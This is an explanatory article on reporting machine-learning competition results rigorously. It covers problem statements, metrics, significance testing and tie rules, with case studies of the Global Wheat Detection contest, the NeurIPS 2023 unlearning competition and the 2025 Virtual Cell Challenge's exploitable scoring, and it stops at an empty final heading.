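# Reporting machine-learning competition results rigorously: problem statement, metric, statistical tests and ablations

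## What a leaderboard shows and what a report must add

In a machine-learning competition, which many fields call a challenge, teams submit solutions to the same task by a set date and organisers score them all by the same rules. The result is a leaderboard, a table that orders the submissions by score. If the organisers keep the task, data and scoring rule open for repeated comparison, these become a benchmark. Codabench, one of several platforms that host competitions, counted 519 new public ones in 2025. Rigorous reporting means doing the work needed, before and after the competition, to say whether the winner would win again, by how much, and why.

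Researchers from nine institutions ran the 2020 Global Wheat Detection contest on Kaggle, a competition platform, to get software that finds wheat heads, the grain-bearing tips of the plant, in photographs of fields. Counting the heads helps to estimate the yield. More than 2,270 teams took part and the top three shared US$15,000, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *USask and GIFS host global software competition to advance digital agriculture*. Third place scored 0.6839 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fourth place scored 0.0001 less, as Pavão points out in *How to judge a competition* (2023), and won no money. Competition rules often state that chance plays no role, partly because many jurisdictions regulate gambling, and Pavão cites the wheat contest as a case where that claim looks doubtful.

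Gaps this small occur elsewhere too. In *Why is the winner the best?*, Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2023) surveyed all 80 competitions at two 2021 medical-imaging conferences. Several organisers reported that the submitted methods performed similarly, sometimes differing only in the fourth decimal place.

### How a competition runs

Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, describe how organisers usually set up a competition. The organisers start with a question and a body of data, and keep part of the data unpublished for scoring. They then try the task themselves to check whether the data can answer the question and whether a trivial approach already solves it. During this dry run they also choose a metric, the rule that turns the outputs of an entry (a team's submission) into a number.

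In the wheat contest, each entry drew boxes around the wheat heads in an image. The metric divided the number of boxes that matched the reference labels by the sum of matched boxes, false boxes and missed heads. It did this at six levels of strictness for what counted as a match, then averaged the results within each image and over all images. On a test set of 1,000 images, raising one image's score from 0.5 to 0.6 raises such an average by 0.0001, which was the gap between third prize and no prize.

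The dry run also yields a baseline, a simple or established method that organisers score by the same rules so that other scores can be compared with it. A leaderboard rank means little without one. In the survey by Eisenmann and colleagues, only 43% of winning algorithms beat the state of the art, and organisers considered the underlying problem solved in 11% of the competitions.

Once the competition opens, teams receive training data with the right answers, build their systems and submit entries. An entry can be a file of predictions or the program itself, which the organisers run on data that the teams never have. In the wheat contest, the organisers ran the programs, and competitors did not have access to the test images.

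Organisers normally split the test cases into a public set and a private set (sometimes called the validation set and the test set). They score each new entry on the public set immediately and post the result, so that teams can follow their own progress. They withhold scores on the private set until the deadline, and those scores decide the final order. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of a handbook for competitors, explains that Kaggle usually splits the cases at random, or by date for time series. Organisers keep a private set because feedback leaks information. A team that submits often enough can work out the public answers by trial and error, or tune its system to the quirks of those cases. Organisers limit the number of submissions for the same reason.

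The open phase generally lasts several months; the wheat contest ran from 4 May to 4 August. After the deadline the organisers compute the private scores and announce the winners, and many competitions stop there. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023), a guide to what should happen afterwards, argues that even the best-conceived competition is of limited use if everyone then returns to their usual activity.

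### Four claims a result may support

People tend to conclude more from a final ranking than it supports. It helps to separate four claims, each needing more evidence than the one before.

1. *This entry scored higher on these cases.* The claim needs both entries' scores on the same cases under the same metric, with labels and scoring code that an outsider can check.
2. *It would score higher on new cases of the same kind.* The claim needs test cases that represent the ones to come and that no team has tuned to, along with an estimate of how much the gap would change from one draw of cases to the next.
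3. *The method would do better if its makers trained it again.* The claim needs several fresh trainings of each method, because an entry is a single product of its method and the next training run will give a somewhat different one.
4. *A named part of the method is the reason.* The claim needs an ablation, which means removing or replacing that part and measuring how the score changes.

Even the modest claim about scores on the test images turned out to be shaky for wheat. *Global Wheat Challenge 2020* (David, Ogidi and colleagues, 2021) re-examines the competition's results. Kaggle's metric had no open implementation, so the organisers wrote their own, which gave similar but not identical scores. They also corrected labelling mistakes that competitors had reported. Changes of this size are harmless when entries are far apart, but the organisers found that in this competition they could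 have changed the ranking drastically.

The claim that mattered to the hosts was the one about new cases. Ian Stavness, a computer scientist at the University of Saskatchewan, wanted software that would work as well for a farmer in a small Saskatchewan town, or in Australia, as on the university's own fields. The organisers therefore put images from Europe and North America in the training data and images from Asia and Australia in the test data. But the metric averaged over images, and one location in Japan contributed 994 labelled images while Nanjing in China contributed 20. An entry could therefore rise a long way on the leaderboard by doing well at the Japanese location alone.

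David and colleagues recomputed the ranking for a sample of the entries, using the corrected labels and weighting each location equally. The runner-up moved to first, the ninth-placed entry to second and the winner to third. The entry that had taken third prize by 0.0001 fell below rank 100. The organisers then ran the runner-up's solution on images from further fields and countries, where it beat their older reference method by 0.05 on average but did better on only 16 of 27 sub-datasets. Dismissing these images as a different kind of case from the contest's would be fair only if someone had defined that kind beforehand, and the stated aim had been a solution for wheat fields in general.

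The wheat competition provides no evidence for or against the claim about retraining. The winners handed over trained weights and the code that applies them, so the organisers' re-scoring compares finished systems. It does not show how the same recipes would perform if trained again. Chance affects training at several points, such as a neural network's random initial weights, and the choice of training examples matters too. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998), Dietterich bases the advice on how many times a researcher can run a learning algorithm. A researcher who can run it only once must rely on a test of that one pair of results. If ten runs are feasible, Dietterich recommends a procedure that retrains on different halves of the data, because it directly measures how much the choice of training set matters.

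Training an entry ten times can take almost as long as all the training done to develop it. In the medical-imaging survey, the final submission took a median of 24 hours to train on a GPU, so ten trainings of such an entry would take 240 hours. The median for all training during development, including failed models, was 267 hours. Organisers who have the code can at least run it repeatedly. Pavão recalls contests that did this and counted each team's worst result to encourage stable methods.

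Claims about what caused a result are easy to make but hard to support. All three winners of the wheat competition had used Mixup, a technique that blends two training images into one, and in interviews they named data augmentation (altering training images to add variety) as one key to their performance. David and colleagues trained a standard detector with and without Mixup. It lowered the place-weighted score from 0.453 to 0.367, and it also lowered the score when they added it to ordinary augmentation. They applied Mixup with a probability of 0.5, against 0.165 in the winning solution, and used a single detector where the winner had combined several, so the experiment does not prove that Mixup lowered the winners' scores. But it does show that we cannot conclude Mixup helps just because every winner used it.

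Eisenmann and colleagues warn that with so many interdependent design choices, it is easy to credit the wrong component. They compared winners with other participants across many competitions and found eight characteristics that seemed to separate the two groups, but none held up after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The comparison included only 22 winners, so it may well have missed real differences.

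### A made-up competition

An invented example illustrates the four claims. Suppose 100 teams enter an image classification competition with a hidden test set of 1,000 images, and the metric is accuracy, the share of images an entry gets right. Entry A finishes first with 860 right and entry B second with 840, so the leaderboard shows 0.860 and 0.840.

The organisers hold more than that, because they know which images each entry got right:

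| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 800 | 60 | 860 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| **Total** | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The two entries are both right on 800 images and both wrong on 100, so those 900 images contribute nothing to the gap. All of it comes from the other 100, where A alone is right on 60 and B alone on 40. If B alone had been right on ten of A's 60, the two would have tied at 850 correct.

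Nobody could recover this table from the leaderboard. The scores would still be 0.860 and 0.840 if A alone were right on 20 images and B alone on none, or if A alone were right on 160 and B alone on 140. A paired comparison, which examines the systems case by case, depends on knowing how many images each system alone got right. Organisers can provide these counts by publishing per-image results.

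For entry A, the claim about these 1,000 images is true if the labels and the scoring code are right. Judging whether 60 against 40 is enough to say anything about new images requires a significance test, which calculates how often a difference at least this large would arise if there were no real difference. Pavão describes a "sad paradox" for organisers, in which having more teams makes the competition look more successful but also raises the risk of picking a winner who merely suited this particular test. The example so far contains no evidence about retraining or causes, because there is only one score per team and no team has removed parts of its system to measure their effect.

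### Who sets the expectations

Conference competition tracks have the most direct influence on organisers because they can reject proposals. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted 16 competitions for 2026. In its reviewing guidelines for that year, it asks for "scientific insight and lasting community resources, not just a leaderboard". Reviewers check whether the metrics suit the scientific question, whether credible baselines exist, whether the rules for held-out data and tie-breaks are unambiguous, and whether the schedule leaves time for analysis after the contest. IJCNN, a conference on neural networks, has similar rules. Its *Call For Competition Proposals* requires organisers to announce the metrics, ranking procedure and tie-breaks, strongly recommends a hidden final test set, and warns top teams that they may have to hand over code and system descriptions.

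These demands mostly support the claims about scores and new cases. In announcing the 2026 selection, the track's chairs praise competitions for the "fair comparison of methods" (NeurIPS, 2026), and a comparison of methods is a claim about retraining. Yet the reviewing guidelines include no questions about repeated training, ablations or confidence intervals, so an organiser can satisfy every item and still publish a ranking of single runs.

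Medical imaging has gone further on reporting. MICCAI, the society for medical image computing, has a special interest group on competitions, and the field has its own reporting checklist, BIAS. Machine-learning journals become involved later, when organisers write up their findings. DMLR, a journal of data-centric machine learning, is reviewing *The Science Behind the Contests* (2025), a handbook for organisers edited by Pavão, Isabelle Guyon and Evelyne Viegas. The handbook has chapters on judging and on the paper that should follow a contest.

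Organisers of NeurIPS 2026 competitions can publish a report on their competition in a dedicated proceedings volume, which guarantees acceptance after a light review, or submit it to the conference's Evaluations & Datasets Track, which has ordinary peer review and no guarantee of acceptance. NeurIPS expects authors in that track to state which claims their evaluation supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations.

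## Writing the problem statement before the competition opens

A problem statement sets out what the organisers want a competition to find out and how they will use the scores to answer that question. They need to finish it before the first entry arrives, because once scores exist, every choice still open favours somebody, as the choice of weighting did in the wheat contest. An organiser who makes such a choice after seeing the scores cannot show that the scores did not influence it.

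Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024) write in *Challenge design roadmap* that perhaps the most common mistake is to launch a competition with an unclear problem definition, an overcomplicated metric or too many questions at once. They recommend one primary question with one simple metric, and separate tracks when two questions matter equally. For example, the M5 forecasting competition had one track for forecasts of a single value and another for estimates of uncertainty, both on the same data.

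### What the statement fixes

The scientific question comes first because the other parts of the problem statement depend on it. If organisers want to know which training method works best, rather than who can build the most accurate system, they must give every team the same data and computing budget. Otherwise they can name a winner but cannot credit the win to a method. Frank Hutter, a machine-learning researcher whose proposal the roadmap quotes, argues that in an open contest the best-staffed team often wins and nobody can tell why its entry did better. He would run separate contests for single components, such as the training procedure, and hold the rest of the system constant.

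Without rules on permitted data and compute, a gap between two entries may reflect a larger compute budget or a pretrained model that had already seen the test images, rather than a better method.

The organisers should name the larger population that the test cases represent. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) considers a coding agent that leads because the benchmark contains many tasks from software projects where it does well, and calculates how much weight would have to shift to other projects before a rival overtook the agent. Nobody can say which weighting is right unless the population has been named.

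Organisers also need to decide what counts as one case. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, found that MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 unique questions. Treating each row as a case counts each question almost four times on average and makes the error bars too narrow. Splitting the rows at random also puts copies of the same question on both sides of the split.

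The problem statement should also specify what an entry receives and what it returns. An entry that receives all test images at once can adapt to them, which is impossible if it receives them one at a time, so the two settings are different tasks. Organisers should also say whether an entry returns a single label or a set of probabilities, since that limits which metrics they can use.

The last part of the problem statement is the quantity to be estimated, which statisticians call the estimand. It might be the accuracy of one finished system on the whole population, or the average accuracy of a method over many training runs. An error bar for a single system covers only the choice of test cases, while one for a method must also cover variation between training runs. If the organisers have not chosen an estimand, readers cannot tell what the error bar means.

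### How large a gap matters, and when entries tie

With enough test cases, a significance test will detect gaps too small for anyone to care about. Before the competition opens, organisers should therefore set a smallest meaningful difference, the smallest gap between two scores that would matter in use. If they choose it after seeing the results, they can choose one that favours a particular entry. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends setting this difference in advance from knowledge of the field. Analysts can also derive it from the scores, but should use separate data to do so. The paper's example is 2 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

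The organisers must also say how the margin will be used to decide whether one entry beats another. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty* tests whether the difference exceeds the margin. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* also uses a margin of 2 points, but compares it with the observed gap and uses the confidence interval only to establish which system is ahead. An entry that leads by 3 points, with an interval from 1 to 5, passes the second rule because 3 is more than 2 and the interval excludes zero. It fails the first because the interval includes gaps smaller than 2.

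For accuracy, some researchers use a margin of 1 percentage point. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) estimated that a classifier's error rate typically changes by 0.0112 when it is trained and tested on entirely different data from the same population, and concluded that smaller improvements are rarely worth pursuing. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, also treats differences under 1 point as practically equivalent. One point is a reasonable default, but the 0.0112 is an estimate of noise, so an organiser can't use it to determine what a user would notice. A margin based on the consequences of errors is easier to defend.

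Organisers also need a rule for ties, and a margin alone can leave the ranking unclear. If entries within 1 point of each other tie, then with scores of 86.0, 85.2 and 84.4, the second entry ties with both the first and the third, but the first beats the third. One solution is to compare every entry only with the top scorer.

### The 2023 unlearning competition

Some tasks are hard to define. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a model without retraining it from scratch, for instance because people have asked a company to delete their data. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz et al., 2024) describes the first NeurIPS competition on the subject, which ran on Kaggle from 11 September to 30 November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams. The organisers trained a model to predict a person's age group from a photograph of their face,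 then supposed that some of the people had withdrawn their images. These images, the forget set, made up about 2% of the training data. Teams submitted code and never saw the images or the models.

The organisers asked that the model behave as if it had never seen the withdrawn images (the forget set). This differs from getting those images wrong, since a model retrained without them still classified 85.6% of them correctly, having learned from other faces.

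Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the forget set, $\mathcal{A}$ the training algorithm and $\mathcal{U}$ the unlearning algorithm. Training and unlearning both involve chance, so each produces a distribution of possible models. The organisers call $\mathcal{U}$ an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning algorithm if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta$$

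and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. In words, whatever property of the model we check, retraining and unlearning produce it about equally often, within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ and a small allowance $\delta$. If both are zero, the two distributions are identical. Earlier definitions required this for every dataset and forget set. The organisers required it only for theirs, so a good score does not promise good results on other deletions.

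Nobody can compare distributions over millions of weights directly, so the organisers turned the definition into a measurement in four steps.

1. For each forget-set image, they recorded one number per model, a rescaled version of the model's confidence in the correct answer.
2. They collected this number from many unlearned models and equally many retrained ones.
3. They tried many simple rules, each with one or two cut-offs, for guessing which group a number came from. Every rule has a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR), which give an estimate
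$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}.$$
They kept the largest estimate, which belongs to the rule that separates the groups best.
4. They gave each image points that halve with every 0.5 increase in $\hat\varepsilon$, and averaged the points to get the forgetting quality $\mathcal{F}$.

If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time in each direction and $\delta$ is negligible, $\hat\varepsilon$ is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The image then scores one sixteenth as many points as an image on which no rule beats guessing. The organisers considered using only the worst image, but many algorithms looked similar by that measure.

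A model could forget well by becoming useless, so the final score also includes accuracy:

$$\text{score}=\mathcal{F}\times\frac{\text{accuracy on kept data, unlearned}}{\text{accuracy on kept data, retrained}}\times\frac{\text{test accuracy, unlearned}}{\text{test accuracy, retrained}}$$

An entry that keeps 90% of the retrained model's accuracy on both sets has its forgetting quality multiplied by 0.81. The formula does not include speed, but the organisers limited running time to roughly a fifth of the time that retraining takes. Sebastian, the method with the best forgetting quality, reset 99% of the model's weights before further training, and the accuracy adjustment lowered its score more than any other method's.

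### What the organisers learned about cost

Estimating $\mathcal{F}$ takes a lot of training. For their later analysis the organisers usually compared 1,024 unlearned with 1,024 retrained models and repeated the estimate 20 times to get confidence intervals. They tried four ways of doing so:

| Way of estimating | Original models to train | Retrained models to train |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 |
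| Bootstrap from a pool | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| One set of each, reused | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| One original model, one set of retrained models | 1 | 1,024 |

The bootstrap redraws models from the pool with replacement instead of training new ones. The first three approaches gave similar scores and ranked the methods in the same order. The approach that needed the least compute underestimated Fanchuan, a leading method. The organisers had used this approach to award the prizes, with 512 retrained models and a single estimate. Fanchuan adds no random noise of its own, so runs that all start from one model may capture too little of the variation among retrained models.

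Several of the leading entries beat existing methods, even after the organisers tuned those methods to the competition's score. The organisers still warn that teams developed their entries for this score, while other researchers had different aims. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, only some of the leading entries stayed ahead after light tuning.

### Criticism since 2023

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, explain what is wrong with starting from one model. If a researcher trains $I$ models and runs the unlearning algorithm $J$ times on each, the variance of the average result is

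$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where the two terms are the variance due to training and to unlearning. With $I=1$, extra unlearning runs shrink only the second term. In their image experiments, most methods varied more from one trained model to the next than from one unlearning run to the next. One method, UNSIR, would have needed about 740 trained models on average for a 95% interval 1 point wide on forget-set accuracy, while another needed only one. The criticism applies to the live scoring, but not to the organisers' later analysis with fresh models.

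Others have questioned the target itself, including Triantafillou, the competition paper's lead author. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the formal definition describes only "untraining", the removal of what particular examples contributed. Making a model lose a dangerous skill requires more, because the model may have learned it from other examples too. The right comparison would then be a model trained without $S^{\text{full}}$, every example of the skill in the training data, of which $S$ is only a sample.

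Retraining a large language model from scratch is too expensive. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, a contest on unlearning in these models, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) therefore dropped the comparison with retrained models. They averaged measures of memorisation, resistance to an attack that guesses what the model trained on, and MMLU accuracy. They also required entries on the larger model to score at least 0.371 on MMLU, three quarters of its score before unlearning. One team averaged 0.711, above the winner's 0.706, but its model scored 0.275 on MMLU. The organisers could disqualify it without dispute because they had set the threshold in advance.

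It can also be unclear what the ideal model is. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied identical unlearning. The loss of accuracy on maths problems varied by over 20% between orders. They conclude that an algorithm using only the forget set cannot reliably reproduce the retrained model when training happened in stages. Their result does not apply to algorithms that also use the retained data, as the leading competition entries did.

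The competition also defined unlearning in terms of a model's weights but measured it using only outputs. Khan and colleagues compared unlearned models with models trained only on the retained data. Of the 170 unlearned models that still performed well, 132 had moved closer to the retrained model in accuracy, but 159 had moved further from it in their internal activations. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise concludes that evaluations based on outputs alone can overstate success. Researchers still use the competition's score, for instance in *When unlearning is free* (2025), while *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes a test that needs no retrained model.

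### Is so much formality worth it?

A sceptic could argue from this history that organisers should pick a sensible score and skip the formal definition. The organisers wrote a precise definition, but it described only part of what people mean by unlearning. Measuring it properly took about 40,000 trained models, and measuring it for large language models would take an infeasible amount of compute.

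Even a sensible score implies a definition, which is harder to criticise if it is unwritten. Because the organisers had written $D\setminus S$, the later paper could identify exactly which set to change. The computationally demanding measurement also provided a standard for checking less demanding ones, and it exposed the weakness of the live scoring. This argument for a demanding definition fails where nobody can run the measurement even once. Organisers should then define something narrower that they can measure, such as whether a model still completes the deleted documents, and limit their claims to that.

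### A statement for the made-up competition

Most competitions need far less mathematics than one on unlearning. If the 1,000 test images were bird photographs that the public sends to a regional recording scheme, a complete statement could read as follows.

- Question: which submitted system names the species most accurately?
- Population: all sightings that the public sends to the scheme this season. The test set is a random sample of 1,000, and the training photographs come from earlier seasons.
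- Unit: one sighting. If a contributor sent several photographs of it, the organisers pick one at random.
- Input and output: the entry receives one photograph at a time and returns one of 20 species names. A missing answer counts as wrong.
- Data and compute: teams may use any public data or pretrained model released before the opening date, and must list them. Entries must process the test set within an hour on one GPU. Training has no limit.
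- Held constant: test photographs, labels, scoring code and hardware. Training data and budgets vary, so the competition compares finished systems and not training methods.
- Quantity to be estimated: $\Delta=p_A-p_B$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that entries A and B correctly name a random sighting from the population. The estimate is the difference in test accuracy.
- Smallest meaningful difference: 1 percentage point. The scheme receives 50,000 sightings a year and volunteers correct the errors, so 1 point saves 500 corrections, the least that would justify changing software.
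- Ties: an entry shares first place with the top scorer if it is less than 1 point behind, or if a paired significance test at the 5% level does not separate them. Entries that share first place split the prize equally.

Entry A leads entry B by 2 points, so they do not tie on margin alone. Whether they share the prize depends on the significance test.

### What NeurIPS 2026 requires

In its 2026 call for competition proposals, NeurIPS asks for a clear scientific question and an evaluation that reflects real-world performance. Proposals must describe the sample size and how well the data represent the question, and address features that leak the answer. Organisers should also set constraints, or provide a standard computing environment, so that groups with fewer resources can compete. The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines also require unambiguous inputs, outputs and success criteria.

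The bird statement covers most of this, but it also includes the unit of analysis, the quantity to be estimated and the smallest meaningful difference, which neither document requests. A proposal that breaks ties by submission time could satisfy the reviewers even if a lead of 0.0001 would win a prize. The proposal template from Escalante and colleagues is stricter on this point, asking organisers to explain how they will compute error bars or judge whether a difference between participants is significant.

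## Choosing the metric and testing it for loopholes

Organisers derive the metric from the problem statement, check that it weighs each kind of error as users would, and then try to get a high score without solving the task. In the bird competition, the first two steps lead to accuracy, because a volunteer has to make one correction for each wrong name, whatever the species, and accuracy counts all wrong names equally.

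Pavão warns that the final ranking is usually very sensitive to the choice of metric. However, when Pavão ranked the final models of an earlier contest, AutoDL, on 66 datasets under many metrics, F1 and the Jaccard score, which both measure the overlap between predicted and true positives, gave very similar rankings. Mean absolute error and mean squared error gave rankings very different from those of the usual classification metrics.

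### What each kind of error costs

Suppose the bird scheme also wants a filter that flags rare species for an expert. Of 1,000 test photographs, 950 show common birds and 50 show rare ones. One entry answers "common" every time, and another makes a real attempt:

| Entry | Common birds right (of 950) | Rare birds right (of 50) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "common" | 950 | 0 | 95.0% | 50.0% |
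| Real filter | 855 | 40 | 89.5% | 85.0% |

Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the accuracy within each class. Pavão's chapter describes it as an average weighted by each class's share of the test set, but that weighting would produce ordinary accuracy.

Balanced accuracy ranks the useful filter higher, but it also fixes how heavily each error counts. Missing one rare bird lowers the score by 0.01, and wrongly flagging one common bird lowers it by about 0.0005, so a miss counts 19 times as much as a false flag. That ratio comes from the class sizes, not the scheme's needs. The useful filter makes 10 misses and 95 false flags, while the entry that never flags anything makes 50 misses. The filter is therefore better if a miss matters to the scheme more than about 2.4 times as much as a false flag. Organisers who can estimate how much each error matters can score entries by the weighted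 total of their errors instead of using either metric.

Pavão suggests recall, the share of actual positives that a system finds, for medical diagnosis, where a missed illness can be fatal. But a system can get perfect recall by declaring everybody ill, so recall is not enough on its own.

### The problem fingerprint

Medical-imaging researchers have turned this reasoning into a questionnaire. In *Metrics reloaded* (2024), Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues ask organisers to describe their task as a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties that affect the choice of metric. Organisers first record the type of task: classifying a whole image, detecting objects, marking all pixels of one kind, or marking each object separately. They then record what users care about (whether some confusions are worse than others, whether the exact outline matters), what the objects look like, how unbalanced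 the data are, how reliable the labels are, and whether the algorithm returns probabilities. Decision trees map the answers to a set of suitable metrics.

The Dice score, a common metric for marking pixels, is twice the overlap between the marked and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas, so the same error lowers the score more on a small object. A system that misses one pixel scores 0.999 on a 400-pixel tumour but 0.857 on a 4-pixel lesion, where the error may just be a doubtful label at the edge. If the organiser has written down that the lesions are tiny, they have a reason to score systems by how many lesions they find instead.

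In the bird competition, all errors are equally serious and the test cases appear in the same proportions as real sightings, so the fingerprint again leads to accuracy as the metric. But the fingerprint describes only the task, not the entrants, who are looking for the easiest way to raise their score.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge of 2025

Arc Institute, a non-profit biomedical research organisation, ran its first Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025. It wanted to know whether a model can replace Perturb-seq, a laboratory experiment in which researchers turn down one gene at a time (a knockdown) and measure the activity, or expression, of all the others. According to the *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the institute measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells under 300 knockdowns. Teams trained models on some of the knockdowns and predicted the effects of others. More than 1,200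 teams submitted results, and the first prize was $100,000.

The organisers used three metrics:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between predicted and measured expression over all 18,000 or so genes.
- The differential expression score (DES) is the share of the genes that really responded to a knockdown that also respond in the prediction.
- The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) compares the predicted effect of a knockdown with the real effects of all the knockdowns and ranks them by distance. It is 1 if the right knockdown is the closest and about 0.5 for guesswork.

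They scaled each metric against a baseline that predicts the average training effect for every knockdown. The baseline scored 0.027 on MAE, 0.106 on DES and 0.514 on PDS, as lcmchris, in *virtual cell challenge*, a participant's account, reports. An entry no better than the baseline got 0 for that metric, a perfect one got 1, and the final score was the average:

$$\frac13\left[\max\!\left(0,\tfrac{0.027-\text{MAE}}{0.027}\right)+\max\!\left(0,\tfrac{\text{DES}-0.106}{0.894}\right)+\max\!\left(0,\tfrac{\text{PDS}-0.514}{0.486}\right)\right]$$

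The formula weights PDS almost twice as heavily as DES, since a gain of 0.1 adds 0.069 to the final score on PDS and 0.037 on DES. It also floors the MAE term at zero, so an entry with an MAE of 0.03 and one with an MAE of 3 both score zero on that term. Once a team has fallen behind the baseline on MAE, further increases in MAE don't lower its score.

In a message that lcmchris quotes, the organisers explained that they chose the floor because a model worse than the baseline on one metric might still do better on others. But almost every model was worse than the baseline on MAE. Most genes respond little to most knockdowns, so a cautious average is hard to beat, and LaPierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, writes that most participants did not try to beat it. The winner had the lowest MAE among the top ten entries, at more than 37 times the baseline's.

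LaPierre, who also competed, considers the floor the organisers' biggest mistake and calculates that without it all of the top 50 would have had negative scores. With no floor at all, however, an MAE 37 times the baseline's would have taken 12 points off a score whose maximum is 1, and the other two metrics would hardly have mattered. A floor at −1 would have taken a third of a point off each exaggerated entry's score.

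### Why exaggerated predictions scored better

The floor removed the penalty for large errors, but teams also gained from making them. LaPierre gives an example with one gene. The right knockdown raises its expression by 1 unit and another knockdown raises it by 0.1. A prediction of 1 is closer to the right answer by 0.9. A prediction of 10 is far too high, but it is 9 from the right answer and 9.9 from the other, so it is also closer by 0.9. A prediction of 0.55, halfway between the two, earns no credit. Overshooting loses no credit but undershooting does, so a team that is unsure benefits from scaling up its predictions.

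Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, derived the general result. Let $\Delta_i$ be the list of real changes, gene by gene, under knockdown $i$, let $\hat\Delta_i$ be the prediction, and let $\Delta_j$ be the real effect of another knockdown. Multiply the prediction by a constant $c$ and compare its squared straight-line distances to the two real effects:

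$$\|c\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_i\|^2-\|c\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|^2=\left(\|\Delta_i\|^2-\|\Delta_j\|^2\right)-2c\left(\hat\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_i-\hat\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j\right)$$

The prediction is closer to the right knockdown when this difference is negative. The first bracket depends only on how strong the two real effects are. If $\Delta_j$ is weak, the bracket is positive and counts against the right match, even when the prediction points in the right direction. The second bracket measures direction, and only this one grows with $c$. For a large enough $c$, the right knockdown is closer whenever

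$$\cos(\hat\Delta_i,\Delta_i)>\frac{\|\Delta_j\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\cos(\hat\Delta_i,\Delta_j).$$

With thousands of genes, the cosine between a prediction and an unrelated effect is usually near zero, so a modest positive cosine with the right effect is enough to exceed the cosines with most other effects.

The competition used a different distance, the sum of absolute differences over genes, but a similar argument applies. Once $c$ is large, the distance for gene $g$ is

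$$|c\hat\Delta_{ig}-\Delta_{jg}|=c|\hat\Delta_{ig}|-\operatorname{sign}(\hat\Delta_{ig})\,\Delta_{jg}.$$

The first term is the same for every knockdown $j$, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking then depends only on whether the predicted change for each gene has the right sign, not on its size, and strongly responding genes count most.

Liu and colleagues also tested this on data, using the effects of 115 knockdowns measured in a leukaemia cell line as predictions for the competition's stem cells. PDS was barely above 0.5 with the competition's distance and close to 0.8 with cosine, which ignores size. The first score stayed near 0.5 when they gave each prediction exactly the right overall size, but it rose sharply and then levelled off as they multiplied the predictions by larger constants.

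### How teams and organisers responded

Liu and colleagues entered the competition themselves, chose their multiplier by cross-validation on the training data, and came third. The second-place entry also accounted for the uneven weights. LaPierre notes that some leading teams named their models "Leaderboard Hacker" and "Hackathon Champion".

Other teams changed the format of their submissions. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported before the deadline that participants had multiplied their scores by inflating the variance of their predictions or taking logarithms, and that random data transformed this way sometimes outscored the top models. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* (Chu) explains how taking logarithms worked on DES, for which teams submitted their own control cells, the untreated cells used for comparison. If a team sent control cells as raw counts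 and treated cells as logarithms, every gene appeared to respond. The scoring code then kept only as many genes as had really responded, choosing those with the largest changes. These were the most active genes, which also respond most often in real cells.

The organisers updated the code to reject mixed formats. Chu then got the same effect by setting all control cells close to zero and submitting average control expression as the prediction for every knockdown. Chu could test this only on training data, where it scored 0.102. The organisers had also fixed a bug in PDS that made the code ignore the direction of differences, and that fix alone lowered the score of the team's best earlier entry from 0.094 to 0.058.

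Arc Institute thought it unfair to change the scoring drastically during the competition, so it added a separate $100,000 Generalist Prize. The organisers ranked the 50 highest-scoring final entries on seven metrics (the original three and four more, mostly correlations between predicted and real effects). Altos Labs, a biotechnology company, won with the best average rank. This left the original contest unchanged, but the organisers still used the disputed score to select the 50 candidates, so a careful entry with a low MAE might have been excluded.

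### Loophole or legitimate property?

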